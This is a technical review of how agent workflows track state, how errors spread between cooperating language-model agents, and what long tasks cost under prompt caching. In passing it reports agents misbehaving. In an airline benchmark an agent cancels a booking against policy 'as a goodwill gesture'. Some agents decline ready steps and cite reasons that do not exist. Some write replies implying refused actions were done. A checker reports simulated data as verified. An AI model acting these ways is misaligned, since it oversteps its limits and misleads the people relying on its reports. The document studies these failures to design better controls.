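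| | Without reasoning | Same runs, looser scoring | With reasoning before each reply | Real tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 38% | 50% | 80% | 34% |
| Displayed checklist | 55% | 79% | 80% | 62% |
| Directive | 84% | 90% | 88% | 96% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The strict scoring in the first column probably understates how well the checklist works. In that test, the agent carried out a step by writing a receipt line in its reply, and strict scoring counted the step as carried out even if the line appeared inside a refusal. The looser scoring counts a line inside a refusal as only a reference to the step, which raises the checklist's score from 55% to 79%.

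With real tool calls, where this ambiguity can't arise, the checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2 over the 50 conversations. Most of the remaining errors were steps the agent ran before their prerequisites were done (20) or without a request (12). A displayed record may therefore be enough to prevent repeated steps, such as a second address change, but less reliable when the agent has to work out which steps are allowed next.

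### Why a self-written ledger did better than an accurate checklist

Zhang and colleagues also let the agent keep its own list of statuses, which nobody checked. With this list, strict success without reasoning was 70%, 15 points higher than with the accurate checklist.

A follow-up experiment suggests an explanation. The researchers took 248 moments when the user asked again for a step that was already finished, and varied one factor at a time.

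| Change to the context | Replies that repeat the step |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21% |
| Accurate checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Accurate checklist added to the system prompt | 21% |
| Directive not to repeat the step, added to the user's message | 1% |
| Agent's earlier receipt line rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply about the step deleted | 79% |

The agent relied heavily on its own earlier receipt line to tell whether a step was finished. Without that line, it repeated steps far more often, and an external checklist only halved the repeats. A ledger in the agent's own replies may work because it adds more of the kind of text the agent already relies on.

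Two results cast doubt on how much this matters. In 24 of the 26 cases where the agent repeated a step on a ten-step project, its own ledger already listed that step as done, so writing the status down didn't reliably prevent the error. And under the looser scoring, the ledger's lead shrinks to 81% against 79%. The position of the text had a clearer effect. The checklist did nothing in the system prompt, where instructions for the whole conversation normally go, and moving the directives there cut strict success from 84% to 39%. Developers who rely on displayed state should put it right beside the new request.

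### What reasoning changes

When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each reply, strict success with the transcript alone rose from 38% to 80%, and none of the differences between adjacent levels was statistically significant at this project size. On a 15-step project with many prerequisites, the checklist still raised success from 63% to 88%. Enforcement did not improve on directives at any of the five project sizes tested with reasoning.

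Reasoning also introduced a new kind of error. The agent sometimes declined a step that was ready to run and cited a reason that didn't exist, such as a clause terminating the project. Enforcement can't correct this error because it can only block actions.

The gain from reasoning depended on a sentence in the instructions saying that each step happens only once. In an earlier version of the test without that sentence, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded in only 29% of conversations when given the transcript alone. The agent treated a new request as a new order, which was a fair reading because the instructions didn't rule it out. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 16 of 32 conversations without the sentence and in all 32 with it. For a strong reasoning model, stating the rule clearly may help as much as building a state machine, at least in conversations of this length.

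### When the code is wrong

Directives and refusals are only as reliable as the state and matching they depend on. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the state under enforcement, strict success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per conversation, and to 41% with about two. Conversations whose only error was a step falsely marked as done all failed, usually because the agent followed the directive and skipped the step. Recomputing the finished steps from the saved receipt log would have corrected at least 97% of the affected decisions.

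Matching each request to the right step is harder to protect. In the main test, the user's requests came from fixed templates, and the matching call almost always found the right step. When another model rephrased the requests, the call still found the right step 98% of the time, but one wrong match is enough to make a conversation fail. On 15-step projects, rephrasing reduced success with directives from 92% to 58%, slightly below the checklist's 61%, and success with enforcement from 100% to 78%. Success with the checklist and the transcript did not fall, because the agent read the message itself. Real customers don't write in templates, so this weakens the case for directives considerably.

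Refusals can also mislead the customer if they reach the agent too late. With Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, the agent received a refusal only on the turn after the action. By then, for 70 of 86 refused actions, it had already written a reply that read as if the work were done. Returning the refusal before the agent wrote its visible reply removed the problem without lowering success.

Even a correct state can permit the wrong action. When the user asked for a step that was blocked by unfinished prerequisites, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes ran the prerequisites and then the step. Code allowed each call because the state permitted it. Refusing every step the user hadn't asked for eliminated these errors in the tool-based test. In the shop, the report agent shouldn't change the address when asked only whether the new one is in the system.

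### Where enforcement pays off

Zhang and colleagues also tried enforcement in the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that SKILL.state ran on. The airline's booking tools don't check its cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it. A model turned the written policy into 16 rules, and code checked every proposed change against those rules and the current database.

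| Qwen3-235B, airline tasks | Success | Changes that broke a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added control | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules displayed | 52% | 4 |
| One warning, which the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | 0 |

Enforcement raised success by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26), but displaying the state achieved nearly the same success, and the differences among the three controls could be due to chance. The case for enforcement here depends on the last column. With a warning alone, the agent sometimes gave in to the customer, and in one case it canceled a booking "as a goodwill gesture" after acknowledging that the policy didn't allow it.

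Enforcement made almost no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate was 73.0% without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of its runs without enforcement contained a violation that the rules could detect, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Its mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted actions, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which a rule about who may cancel can't detect.

A developer can therefore estimate the benefit before building anything, by replaying old runs and counting the actions that a check in code would have blocked. Putting the check in the tool may also be simpler. The tools in the retail part of τ²-bench already block repeats of an operation allowed only once per order.

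Enforcement reduced performance on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent has to notice when each of 81 tasks falls due. The signal may be an event in a short story, a time on a clock that the agent must remember to check, or a change in a channel it must query. A record can list what each task is waiting for, but an agent still has to judge whether the task is due. The scores are F1, which falls when the agent misses due tasks or acts on tasks that aren't due.

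| PM-Bench, F1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-written ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Displayed record | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement of a model's judgment of what is due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Enforcement of finished and canceled tasks only | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For Qwen3.6-35B, code that enforced another model call's judgment refused about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. Displaying the record was best or tied for best with both models. It also beat the self-written ledger, whereas the ledger did better in the purchasing test. The figures come from four runs of a single simulated week, so small gaps mean little, but the drop to 0.55 is large.

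Code can check whether the shop's order system has already changed an address, and can safely refuse a second paid change unless the customer has ordered one. No database field shows whether a worried message from the customer calls for a follow-up email, so the agent should see the record and decide that for itself.

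## How errors travel between agents

Suppose a workflow has twenty steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and the result is correct only if every step is. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. A check after each step that catches and repairs 90% of the errors would cut the error rate per step from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a correct result would rise to 0.998²⁰, or 96%. With n steps, an error rate e and a share c of errors repaired,

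P(all correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For the shop's four agents, the same figures give 92% without checks and 99% with them.

The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, which is rarely true of agents that read one another's work. If the lookup agent wrongly records "no label", the policy agent may pass the error on by approving the change. The address agent may correct it if the order system refuses the change and explains why. The report agent may make it worse by promising a delivery date.

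Errors can also have a common cause. If all twenty steps failed on the same 2% of tasks and no others, the workflow would succeed 98% of the time, far more often than the formula predicts. But a checker that runs on the same model would probably fail on those tasks too, so it would repair far fewer than 90% of the errors. Predicting how a workflow will perform therefore requires knowing both the accuracy of each step and what happens to errors after they enter the workflow.

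### Planting a fault at the first stage

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted one of five faults at the first stage of a chain of calculations, where each stage uses the previous stage's result. The faults were a failing tool, an ambiguous instruction, polluted context, conflicting results from sub-agents and an action taken too early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out all the stages, so this was one agent simulating a team. The table shows how many later stages went wrong on average.

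| Stages in the chain | Most that could go wrong | The four other faults, average | Ambiguous instruction only | Failing tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 3.7 | 0 |

The design causes most of this growth, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A stage that receives a wrong number passes one on even if its own arithmetic is perfect, so three of the faults corrupted every later stage at every length. The other two columns are more informative about the model. It guessed the intended meaning of the ambiguous instruction about a third of the time, and when the tool failed, it did the calculation by hand.

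That second result depends on the setting. When the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles, the model recovered from the failing tool in only 70% of runs, and an average of 0.6 later stages went wrong. A tool error stays contained only if the agent can do the tool's job itself, and no agent in the shop can tell by reasoning alone whether a parcel has a label.

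Retrying the stage didn't help with polluted context, conflicting results or premature action, because the fault was still there on the second attempt. Supplying a correct value from the previous stage did help. With that value and permission to fix anomalies, the model recovered from 67% of the faults unrelated to tools, compared with 8% when it had permission alone. The comparison rests on only 24 pairs of runs, but the gap is large. It suggests that telling an agent to be skeptical achieves little if the agent has nothing to check against.

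### One agent's error and everyone's error

Agents are not always arranged in a chain. In many teams, several agents read the same material, so an error in it reaches them all at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared false information in the shared input with false information in one agent's input. They tested six workflows, including a sequence, a debate and a vote, using three Qwen models and questions that require facts from several documents.

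False information in the shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when it was introduced at a single agent. The size of the drop also depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B and a false fact in the shared input, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

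A state record that every agent reads is a shared input in this sense. If the lookup agent sends a wrong status only to the policy agent, the others may still notice the label when they use the order system, but if it writes the status to the shared store, all of them start from it. This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues corrupted the task material rather than a record, but it is a reason to check entries in a shared store more strictly than single messages.

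Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far one false claim spread through teams of different shapes. They counted the agents that repeated the claim or relied on it, but not those that mentioned it only to reject it.

| Shape of the team | Agents that adopted the false claim by the end |
| --- | --- |
| Star, with one agent at the center | 100% |
| Mesh | 98% |
| Layers, each passing its work to the next | 92% |
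| Layers with links between agents side by side | 82% |

The claim reached most agents in every network shape, though it spread more slowly in the mesh. In the curves that Xie and colleagues fitted to these data, an agent that had adopted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it.

This can be consistent with the finding that an error at one agent lowers accuracy by only a few points, because an agent can adopt a false claim and still answer correctly if the answer doesn't depend on it. The other agents in Yu's experiment also still had clean material to work from, which probably protected them.

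Measured error rates also depend on how researchers count errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which three agents planned a trip and one had been given the wrong destination. An automatic judge marked agents down for reporting a teammate's mistake, which makes a team that catches errors look like one that spreads them.

### Predicting the damage from single agents

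Injecting errors into a whole workflow is laborious, so Yu and colleagues tried to predict the damage from measurements of single agents. They ran each workflow with and without an injected error and scored how much the text changed at every agent, in four respects: factual errors, unsupported claims, faithfulness to the source and relevance. For each agent v they then fitted two matrices:

x_in = A_v f_v  and  x_out = M_v x_in

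Here f_v lists the changes in the material and messages that the agent draws on, A_v describes how much of those changes reaches its input, and M_v describes how much of the input change carries over to its output. An agent dampens errors when the values in M_v are small and passes them on when they are large. Multiplying the matrices along the workflow graph gives a predicted change in the final output.

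The predictions ranked the tested conditions well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured responses, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a matrix fitted directly from the first input to the final output. The size of the change was much harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the directly fitted matrix's 0.25 to 0.26. The method also predicts changes in text rather than wrong answers, and it relies on a language model to score those changes.

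The method seems useful for finding weak points. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, it identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a rule that looked only at local changes. Local changes can mislead because an agent late in the chain can change a lot just because its input did.

### Errors that shrink along the chain

Later agents can also correct earlier agents' errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that the models made themselves. One agent answered a factual question on a topic such as DNA or the Roman Empire, and one or two more agents revised the answer, each reading everything written before. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts and a model judge.

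In chains of three agents, the score for unsupported claims improved, falling from 0.42 to 0.27. From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19% became less wrong, while 21% stayed false and 7% got worse. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% were true claims that the next agent distorted or removed. These losses help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%. For example, a reviser that cuts whatever it can't confirm might also cut the customer's request for email.

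The headline decline of 0.15 probably overstates the correction. GPT-5.3's average over all its answers matches the average for first place in the chain to six decimals, and Llama-3-70B's matches the average for third place. The models therefore seem to have kept fixed positions, and some of the decline may only mean that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3. A smaller comparison varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it went first, and chains that ended with it scored about 0.33. That is a decline of roughly 0.09, which is still considerable.

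Together with the planted faults, this suggests that agents correct errors when they have independent information about the subject. A model can use its training to correct another agent's claim about DNA, but its only information about order 7718 comes from the record or the order system.

### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Experiments with planted errors can't show which errors arise in ordinary runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks into 14 types, such as repeating steps, failing to ask for clarification and checking a result incorrectly. These types give developers a common vocabulary, but they describe symptoms, and the same symptom can have quite different causes.

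In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and labeled 44 of the runs "incorrect verification". The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of those, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff in 6, a misread result in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A developer who knows only that the checker failed can't tell which kind of error it should have looked for.

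Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run and then passed through about five recorded steps before the failure became visible, so agents had several chances to stop them.

| What happened before the failure | Runs, out of 95 |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence against the error appeared in the transcript | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
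| The response fully removed the error | 0 |

In 41 runs, the evidence was in some agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When a coordinator noticed that the team was stuck in a loop, it usually changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the loop returned in another form.

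The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence and succeed. Claude annotated the runs, and for 88 of them its choice of the first error was within one step of an earlier human label 59% of the time. Human annotators labeled 2,620 runs for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, and their labels partly support this account. Failures in those runs mostly began with errors of reasoning or planning, not with the most common mistakes.

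Some failures start outside the agents. In one set of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator in 26. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 answers.

### What the final answer hides

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, corrupted the material that agents extract from attached files, for example by swapping table columns or adding scanner-like noise. They ran the same workflow on clean and corrupted versions of 32 tasks with three models, and compared the outcomes and the sequence of steps in 614 pairs of runs.

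| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sequence of steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different sequence of steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

A developer who scores only final answers would count the 40.3% as undamaged. In one of these runs, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells caused the agents to take nine steps instead of three to reach the same answer. These runs used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run. Some of the detours may be ordinary variation, since repeated clean runs also differed a little. Reaching the same outcome as the clean run doesn't make an answer correct, because the clean run could have been wrong.

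A developer who monitors the process, by contrast, misses the 15.3%. When an image had a watermark over it, the agents ran in the usual order and called the usual tools, but left entries out of the final list. Nothing failed and the cost was normal. A false address status in the shop would look similar, because all four agents would finish on time and the answer would read well.

### What changes when agents pass on a record

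A compact record keeps many errors from reaching other agents because it omits abandoned guesses, failed attempts and mistaken notes unless the sender puts them into a field. Omitting them also prevents some of the damage that a model's own earlier mistakes cause when it rereads them.

An error that does get into a field is in a better position than it was in the transcript. In the shop's transcript, the lookup agent's note that there is no label would stand near the order system's reply, which includes the time the label was printed. The record would contain only this:

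```
"order_status": "packed, no label"
```

The policy agent sees a short fact that looks current, in the place where it expects facts. Nothing shows the agent that the value came from a misreading, and it has no reply from the order system to check the value against. Such a record leaves out the correct value from the previous stage, which raised recovery from 8% to 67% in one experiment. The Dealog system, whose agents read a shared log, also lost more accuracy on corrupted evidence when its agents could no longer see the whole log.

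On the other hand, Wang and colleagues found that agents in failed runs mostly ignored the contrary evidence in front of them. Keeping the full transcript preserves the means of correction, but it doesn't ensure that any agent will use them. A record that puts a little evidence right beside the claim may do better than either:

```
"order_status": {
  "value":   "packed, no label",
  "source":  "get_order, entry 9",
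  "excerpt": "status=packed; label_printed=14:02",
  "read_at": "14:05"
}
```

Here the contradiction is one line away from the false value. The extra fields add perhaps thirty tokens, so a designer would reserve them for facts that high-stakes actions depend on.

### Checks on form and references to sources

The usual remedies catch different errors. This is how they would work in the shop:

| Error | Schema check | Reference to the source | Several agents vote |
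| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order number is missing | Catches it | Not needed | Not needed |
| The lookup agent misreads the label status | Misses it | Catches it if an agent opens the source | Catches it if each voter repeats the lookup, but not if all read the finished record |
| The lookup agent invents a status | Misses it | Catches it if code requires a real tool result | The same |
| The order system itself is out of date | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
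| The policy agent misapplies a clear rule once | Misses it | May catch it | Usually catches it |
| The rule is ambiguous and the model always misreads it | Misses it | May catch it | Misses it |

Developers can extend a schema check to test whether a value is plausible as well as whether it has the right type. Mazhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that calculates, from a misread table, growth greater than the company's total revenue. A range check would reject that figure before any other agent received it, but most false values in the shop would be plausible enough to pass.

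For every failed run, Wang and colleagues had the annotator judge which control would have addressed the error most directly. The annotator most often chose tracking the source of stored facts, in 20 of the 95 runs, mostly cases in which an agent had invented something. A rule that no claim enters the record without a source would have blocked those. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence would have helped in more runs (74%), but it was less often the most direct remedy. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or task description. These are an annotator's judgments, and the researchers didn't rerun any of the tasks with the controls in place.

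A source reference helps catch errors only if it is checked, so the workflow should include that step. The simplest check is code that compares the value in the field with the cited tool result. If the comparison needs judgment, a separate agent can do it, ideally before the policy agent acts.

### A million steps with a vote at each one

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested small contexts on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 disks.

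Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. That position is a compact record in its purest form, since nothing else about the past matters. For every step, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls agree on the same alternative, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

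P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each step is right 98% of the time, as in the earlier example, requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of getting twenty steps in a row right from 67% to 99.98%. For a million steps, a lead of five gives a 99.6% chance of getting them all right. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

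The system also discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, instead of repairing it as many developers would. About 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens contained errors, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter replies. Repairing badly formatted replies increased the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, and voting can't correct such shared errors. A failed schema check may be a sign that the content is wrong too. In a workflow with small steps, discarding the reply and asking again is probably safer than fixing its format.

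### Where the votes go wrong together

Voting worked because the errors on this puzzle were close to independent. In two passes over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes 168 moves, far fewer than a million.

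When asked for one move at a time, o4-mini never finished the puzzle. With voting, it succeeded in 16% of runs. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. The formula above applies only when p is greater than 0.5. Below that, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Each call included only the current position, so the model couldn't detect an earlier mistake and go back.

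The remedy was to have the model predict eight moves ahead when the votes on a move disagreed, both from the current position and from the one before. The system discarded predictions that contradicted moves already made. Looking ahead gives the model a chance to revise a bad move, because a bad move often leads to trouble within a few steps. The change raised the success rate from 16% to 56%. Different models struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might work better than a vote among copies of one, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test that.

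The million-step result may not carry over to the shop for other reasons too. The researchers gave the model the strategy, so it only had to execute it. They could count votes by checking whether moves matched exactly, but two good emails to a customer can differ in every sentence. A wrong sample in a puzzle also does no harm, whereas three agents can't each issue a refund as a trial. They would have to vote on the proposed refund before code issues it.

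The biggest difference is that the record of order 7718, unlike the position of the disks, is incomplete. Ten report agents that read it would all lack the request for email, so even a unanimous vote to telephone the customer would not be evidence that telephoning was right. Voting protects against careless reading of the record, but not against errors or omissions in the record unless the voters go back to the sources.

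### The experiment that is missing

The injection studies here varied the length of the chain, the shape of the team, the type of error or where it entered, but none varied the format of the messages between agents. The claim that records stop stray errors but make false entries seem authoritative is therefore an inference from related results.

To test this directly, researchers could plant the same error in the same workflow and change only the handoff, using a full transcript, a prose summary, a plain record and a record with sources. The last three should be equally long, so that they differ only in format. The researchers would then count how many later agents rely on the error and how many correct it, and check whether the final result is wrong. They should place the error in the evidence in some runs, where a careful sender could filter it out, and in the finished record in others,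 where only the receiver could catch it. They should also include runs with no planted error and count how often agents reject true entries, because an agent that doubts everything would otherwise score best on correction.

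## What long tasks cost

Checking a source or taking a vote requires extra model calls, so the price of a call limits how many checks a workflow can afford. On a long task, most of the input is text the model has already received, because every call resends the context. A short record avoids most of this repetition, but it cuts the cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts the tokens, and sometimes it saves no money.

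### How the input grows

Suppose every call includes F tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and every step adds d tokens to the transcript. Call number t then contains F + (t − 1)d tokens, and n calls contain

nF + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. If the agent instead reads a record of R tokens and the latest d tokens, the total is n(F + R + d), which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

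For a 100-step task with 2,000 fixed tokens, 500 new tokens per step and an 800-token record, the total input is 2.675 million tokens for the transcript version and 0.33 million for the record version, about an eighth as many. At 200 steps, the totals are 10.35 million and 0.66 million. These figures assume that the record stays at 800 tokens. If it gained 50 tokens per step, the record version's total would also grow quadratically, with a quadratic term one-tenth the size of the transcript version's.

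### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching reduces this gap because a transcript changes only at its end. In the 100-step example, 51,500 of the transcript's input tokens are new and the other 2,623,500 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as about 314,000 full-price tokens. In the record version, only the 2,000 fixed tokens repeat, and the other 1,300 in each call are charged at full price, for a total equivalent to about 152,000 full-price tokens. With caching, the transcript version costs about twice as much as the record version, instead of about eight times as much.

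Some discounts are now larger than that, but providers also charge for writing text to the cache. These multiples of the normal input price come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and the price pages of OpenAI and Google, as of late 2026:

| Provider | Reading repeated tokens | Writing to the cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 for five minutes, 2 for an hour |
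| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | 0.1 on most models, 0.05 on GPT-6.2 Astra and three others | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.1 | Hourly storage charge |

The next table repeats the example with a write charge of 1.25, assuming that the record version caches only its fixed instructions. The totals are in full-price tokens.

| Price of repeats | Example | Transcript | Record | Record is cheaper from |
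| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No caching | 2,675,000 | 330,000 | 7 steps |
| 0.1 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 327,000 | 152,000 | 31 steps |
| 0.05 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 196,000 | 142,000 | 58 steps |
| 0.025 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 130,000 | 137,000 | 112 steps |

At Fable's prices, the 100-step transcript is slightly cheaper than the record. A short job such as order 7718 would probably be cheaper with a transcript on any of these models. But the transcript's cost grows quadratically even with the discount, and at 1,000 steps it would be about five times the record's cost on Fable.

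Some models also cost more per token when the input is long. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and cached tokens count toward that limit. The example transcript would cross it at step 198. OpenAI's October price list, *Flagship models*, sets the long-context input price at double the normal one.

### Handoffs and pauses

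The calculation so far assumes one agent that never stops. A cache can reuse text only up to the first difference, and the tool descriptions and instructions come before the conversation. If the policy agent passes its transcript to an address agent with different tools and instructions, the whole transcript costs full price, plus the charge for writing it to the cache.

If four agents take 25 steps each and pass on the whole transcript, with repeated input counted at a tenth of the full rate, the total rises from 327,000 to about 418,000. If they pass on compact records instead, it rises only from 152,000 to 159,000. Developers can avoid some of this increase by giving every agent the same list of tools while restricting which ones each may call, and by putting each agent's own instructions at the end. OpenAI's interface supports both.

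Pauses have a similar effect. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If the shop waits an hour for the fraud team, the next call has to process everything again. For a 50,000-token transcript, that costs as much as 62,500 full-price tokens, compared with 5,000 for reading it from the cache.

### Where to put the record

When an agent rewrites its record, it loses the discount from the first changed character on, so text that rarely changes should come first:

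```
1  tool descriptions                      same for every order
2  instructions and policy                same for every order
3  order number, customer's request       same for this order
4  finished steps and receipts            new entries go at the end
5  current status, remaining steps        may change at any step
6  latest tool result                     new every time
```

If 600 of the record's 800 tokens stay the same and come first, the record version's cost falls from 152,000 to about 99,000 when repeated tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price. At Fable's prices, it falls from 137,000 to 80,000, well below the transcript's 130,000. Field order alone can decide which version is cheaper. Putting changing fields last may also improve accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues' checklist reduced repeated steps only when it was placed next to the new message.

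The cache setting also matters. Anthropic's automatic mode saves everything up to the end of the last block of text. In the record version, that block changes with every call, so the agent would pay the write charge each time and never get a discount. The example would cost 412,500, more than the transcript. Developers can avoid this by setting the cache to end after the fixed instructions. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) recommends caching only stable content and keeping changing values out of the system prompt.

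A single misplaced value can make an agent more expensive to run. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a customer-service agent could not reuse its instructions from one ticket to the next because the ticket number was at the top. *TokenPilot* (2026) replaced such changing values with fixed placeholders and cut the cost of a set of tasks from $8.31 to $4.35. Removing unneeded text then lowered the cost to $2.87, a smaller saving than the placeholders gave.

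### When shortening a transcript pays for itself

An agent can also keep its transcript for a while and then replace the old part with a record. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a formula for the net saving:

S = p_r·N·Δ − (p_w·L + C_llm) − Σ C_j

Here Δ is the number of tokens removed and N is the number of calls still to come, so the first term is what the agent saves on cache reads at price p_r. L is the amount of text it must write to the cache again at price p_w, C_llm is the cost of having a model write the shorter version, and the last term adds up any extra calls the agent makes because it lost something it needed.

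Suppose an agent has 2,000 tokens of instructions, 20,000 tokens of old transcript and 4,200 tokens of recent transcript, and it replaces the old transcript with an 800-token record. If repeated input is billed at a tenth of the normal input price and output at five times that price, the replacement costs as much as about 12,900 full-price input tokens. It saves the equivalent of 1,920 such tokens on each later call, so it recovers its cost on the seventh call. At Fable's prices, that takes 23 calls.

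Changing text that is already cached means rebuilding the cache, which is a reason to replace text in batches. *CADOC* (2026) identifies passages that can be removed, but waits to remove them until the expected saving covers the cost of rebuilding. Shortening a tool result before it enters the context avoids the rebuild, because nothing in the cache changes.

Lost information can cancel the saving. *Context Has a Price* (2026) reports that two ways of removing old tool results from a coding agent's context would save 14% to 22% if the agent's actions stayed the same. In live runs, agents may take more steps to compensate for the missing information. In the main comparisons, which used Qwen models, removal in batches was cheaper only when cached input cost at least a quarter of the normal price. All the cached prices in the table above are lower than that.

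### A robot that reports back

*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured both token use and dollar cost in a robotics experiment with simulated tabletop tasks such as stacking cubes. The main agent hands each subgoal to a subagent, which studies the camera images, chooses how to grip an object and corrects failed attempts. The main agent never sees the subagent's full history, but receives a report with the outcome, the reason for it, the current image and any unresolved problems.

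The researchers compared this with a single agent that used the same model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), tools and instructions but did all the work in one conversation. Each version made 120 attempts.

| Per attempt | With subagents | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Average input per call | 13,070 tokens | 55,010 tokens |
| Total tokens | 596,800 | 2,909,000 |
| Cost | $0.511 | $1.221 |
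| Successes in 120 attempts | 54 | 49 |

The single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens as the version with subagents but cost only 2.4 times as much, because its tokens averaged 42 cents per million rather than 86. Caching probably explains much of this difference in price, although output tokens, which are more expensive, also make up a smaller share of the total when the input is longer. The difference in successes could easily be chance. The saving from using subagents is more convincing, since both versions made almost the same number of calls.

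The token savings reported for SKILL.state and PACT would probably shrink in the same way if the researchers had measured dollars.

### Experiments in a loop

*Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) compared two agents that repeatedly propose a change, test it and use the result to choose the next one. One agent reread the full history of experiments every time. The other read at most 20 recent messages and a short state summary containing the best result and the last five experiments.

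On a task to speed up a Python function over 40 rounds, the first agent used 1,275,000 tokens and the second used 627,000. Their final programs ran 1.87 and 1.91 times as fast as the original, a difference within noise. On a second task, choosing settings for a prediction model over 15 rounds, the first agent used 24,465 tokens and the second used 2,492.

The ratio of nearly ten on that second task is doubtful. Jabbarvaziri estimated the token counts instead of taking them from bills, and the estimates come to only about 90 input tokens per round for the second agent, too few to hold five experiments of roughly 200 tokens each.

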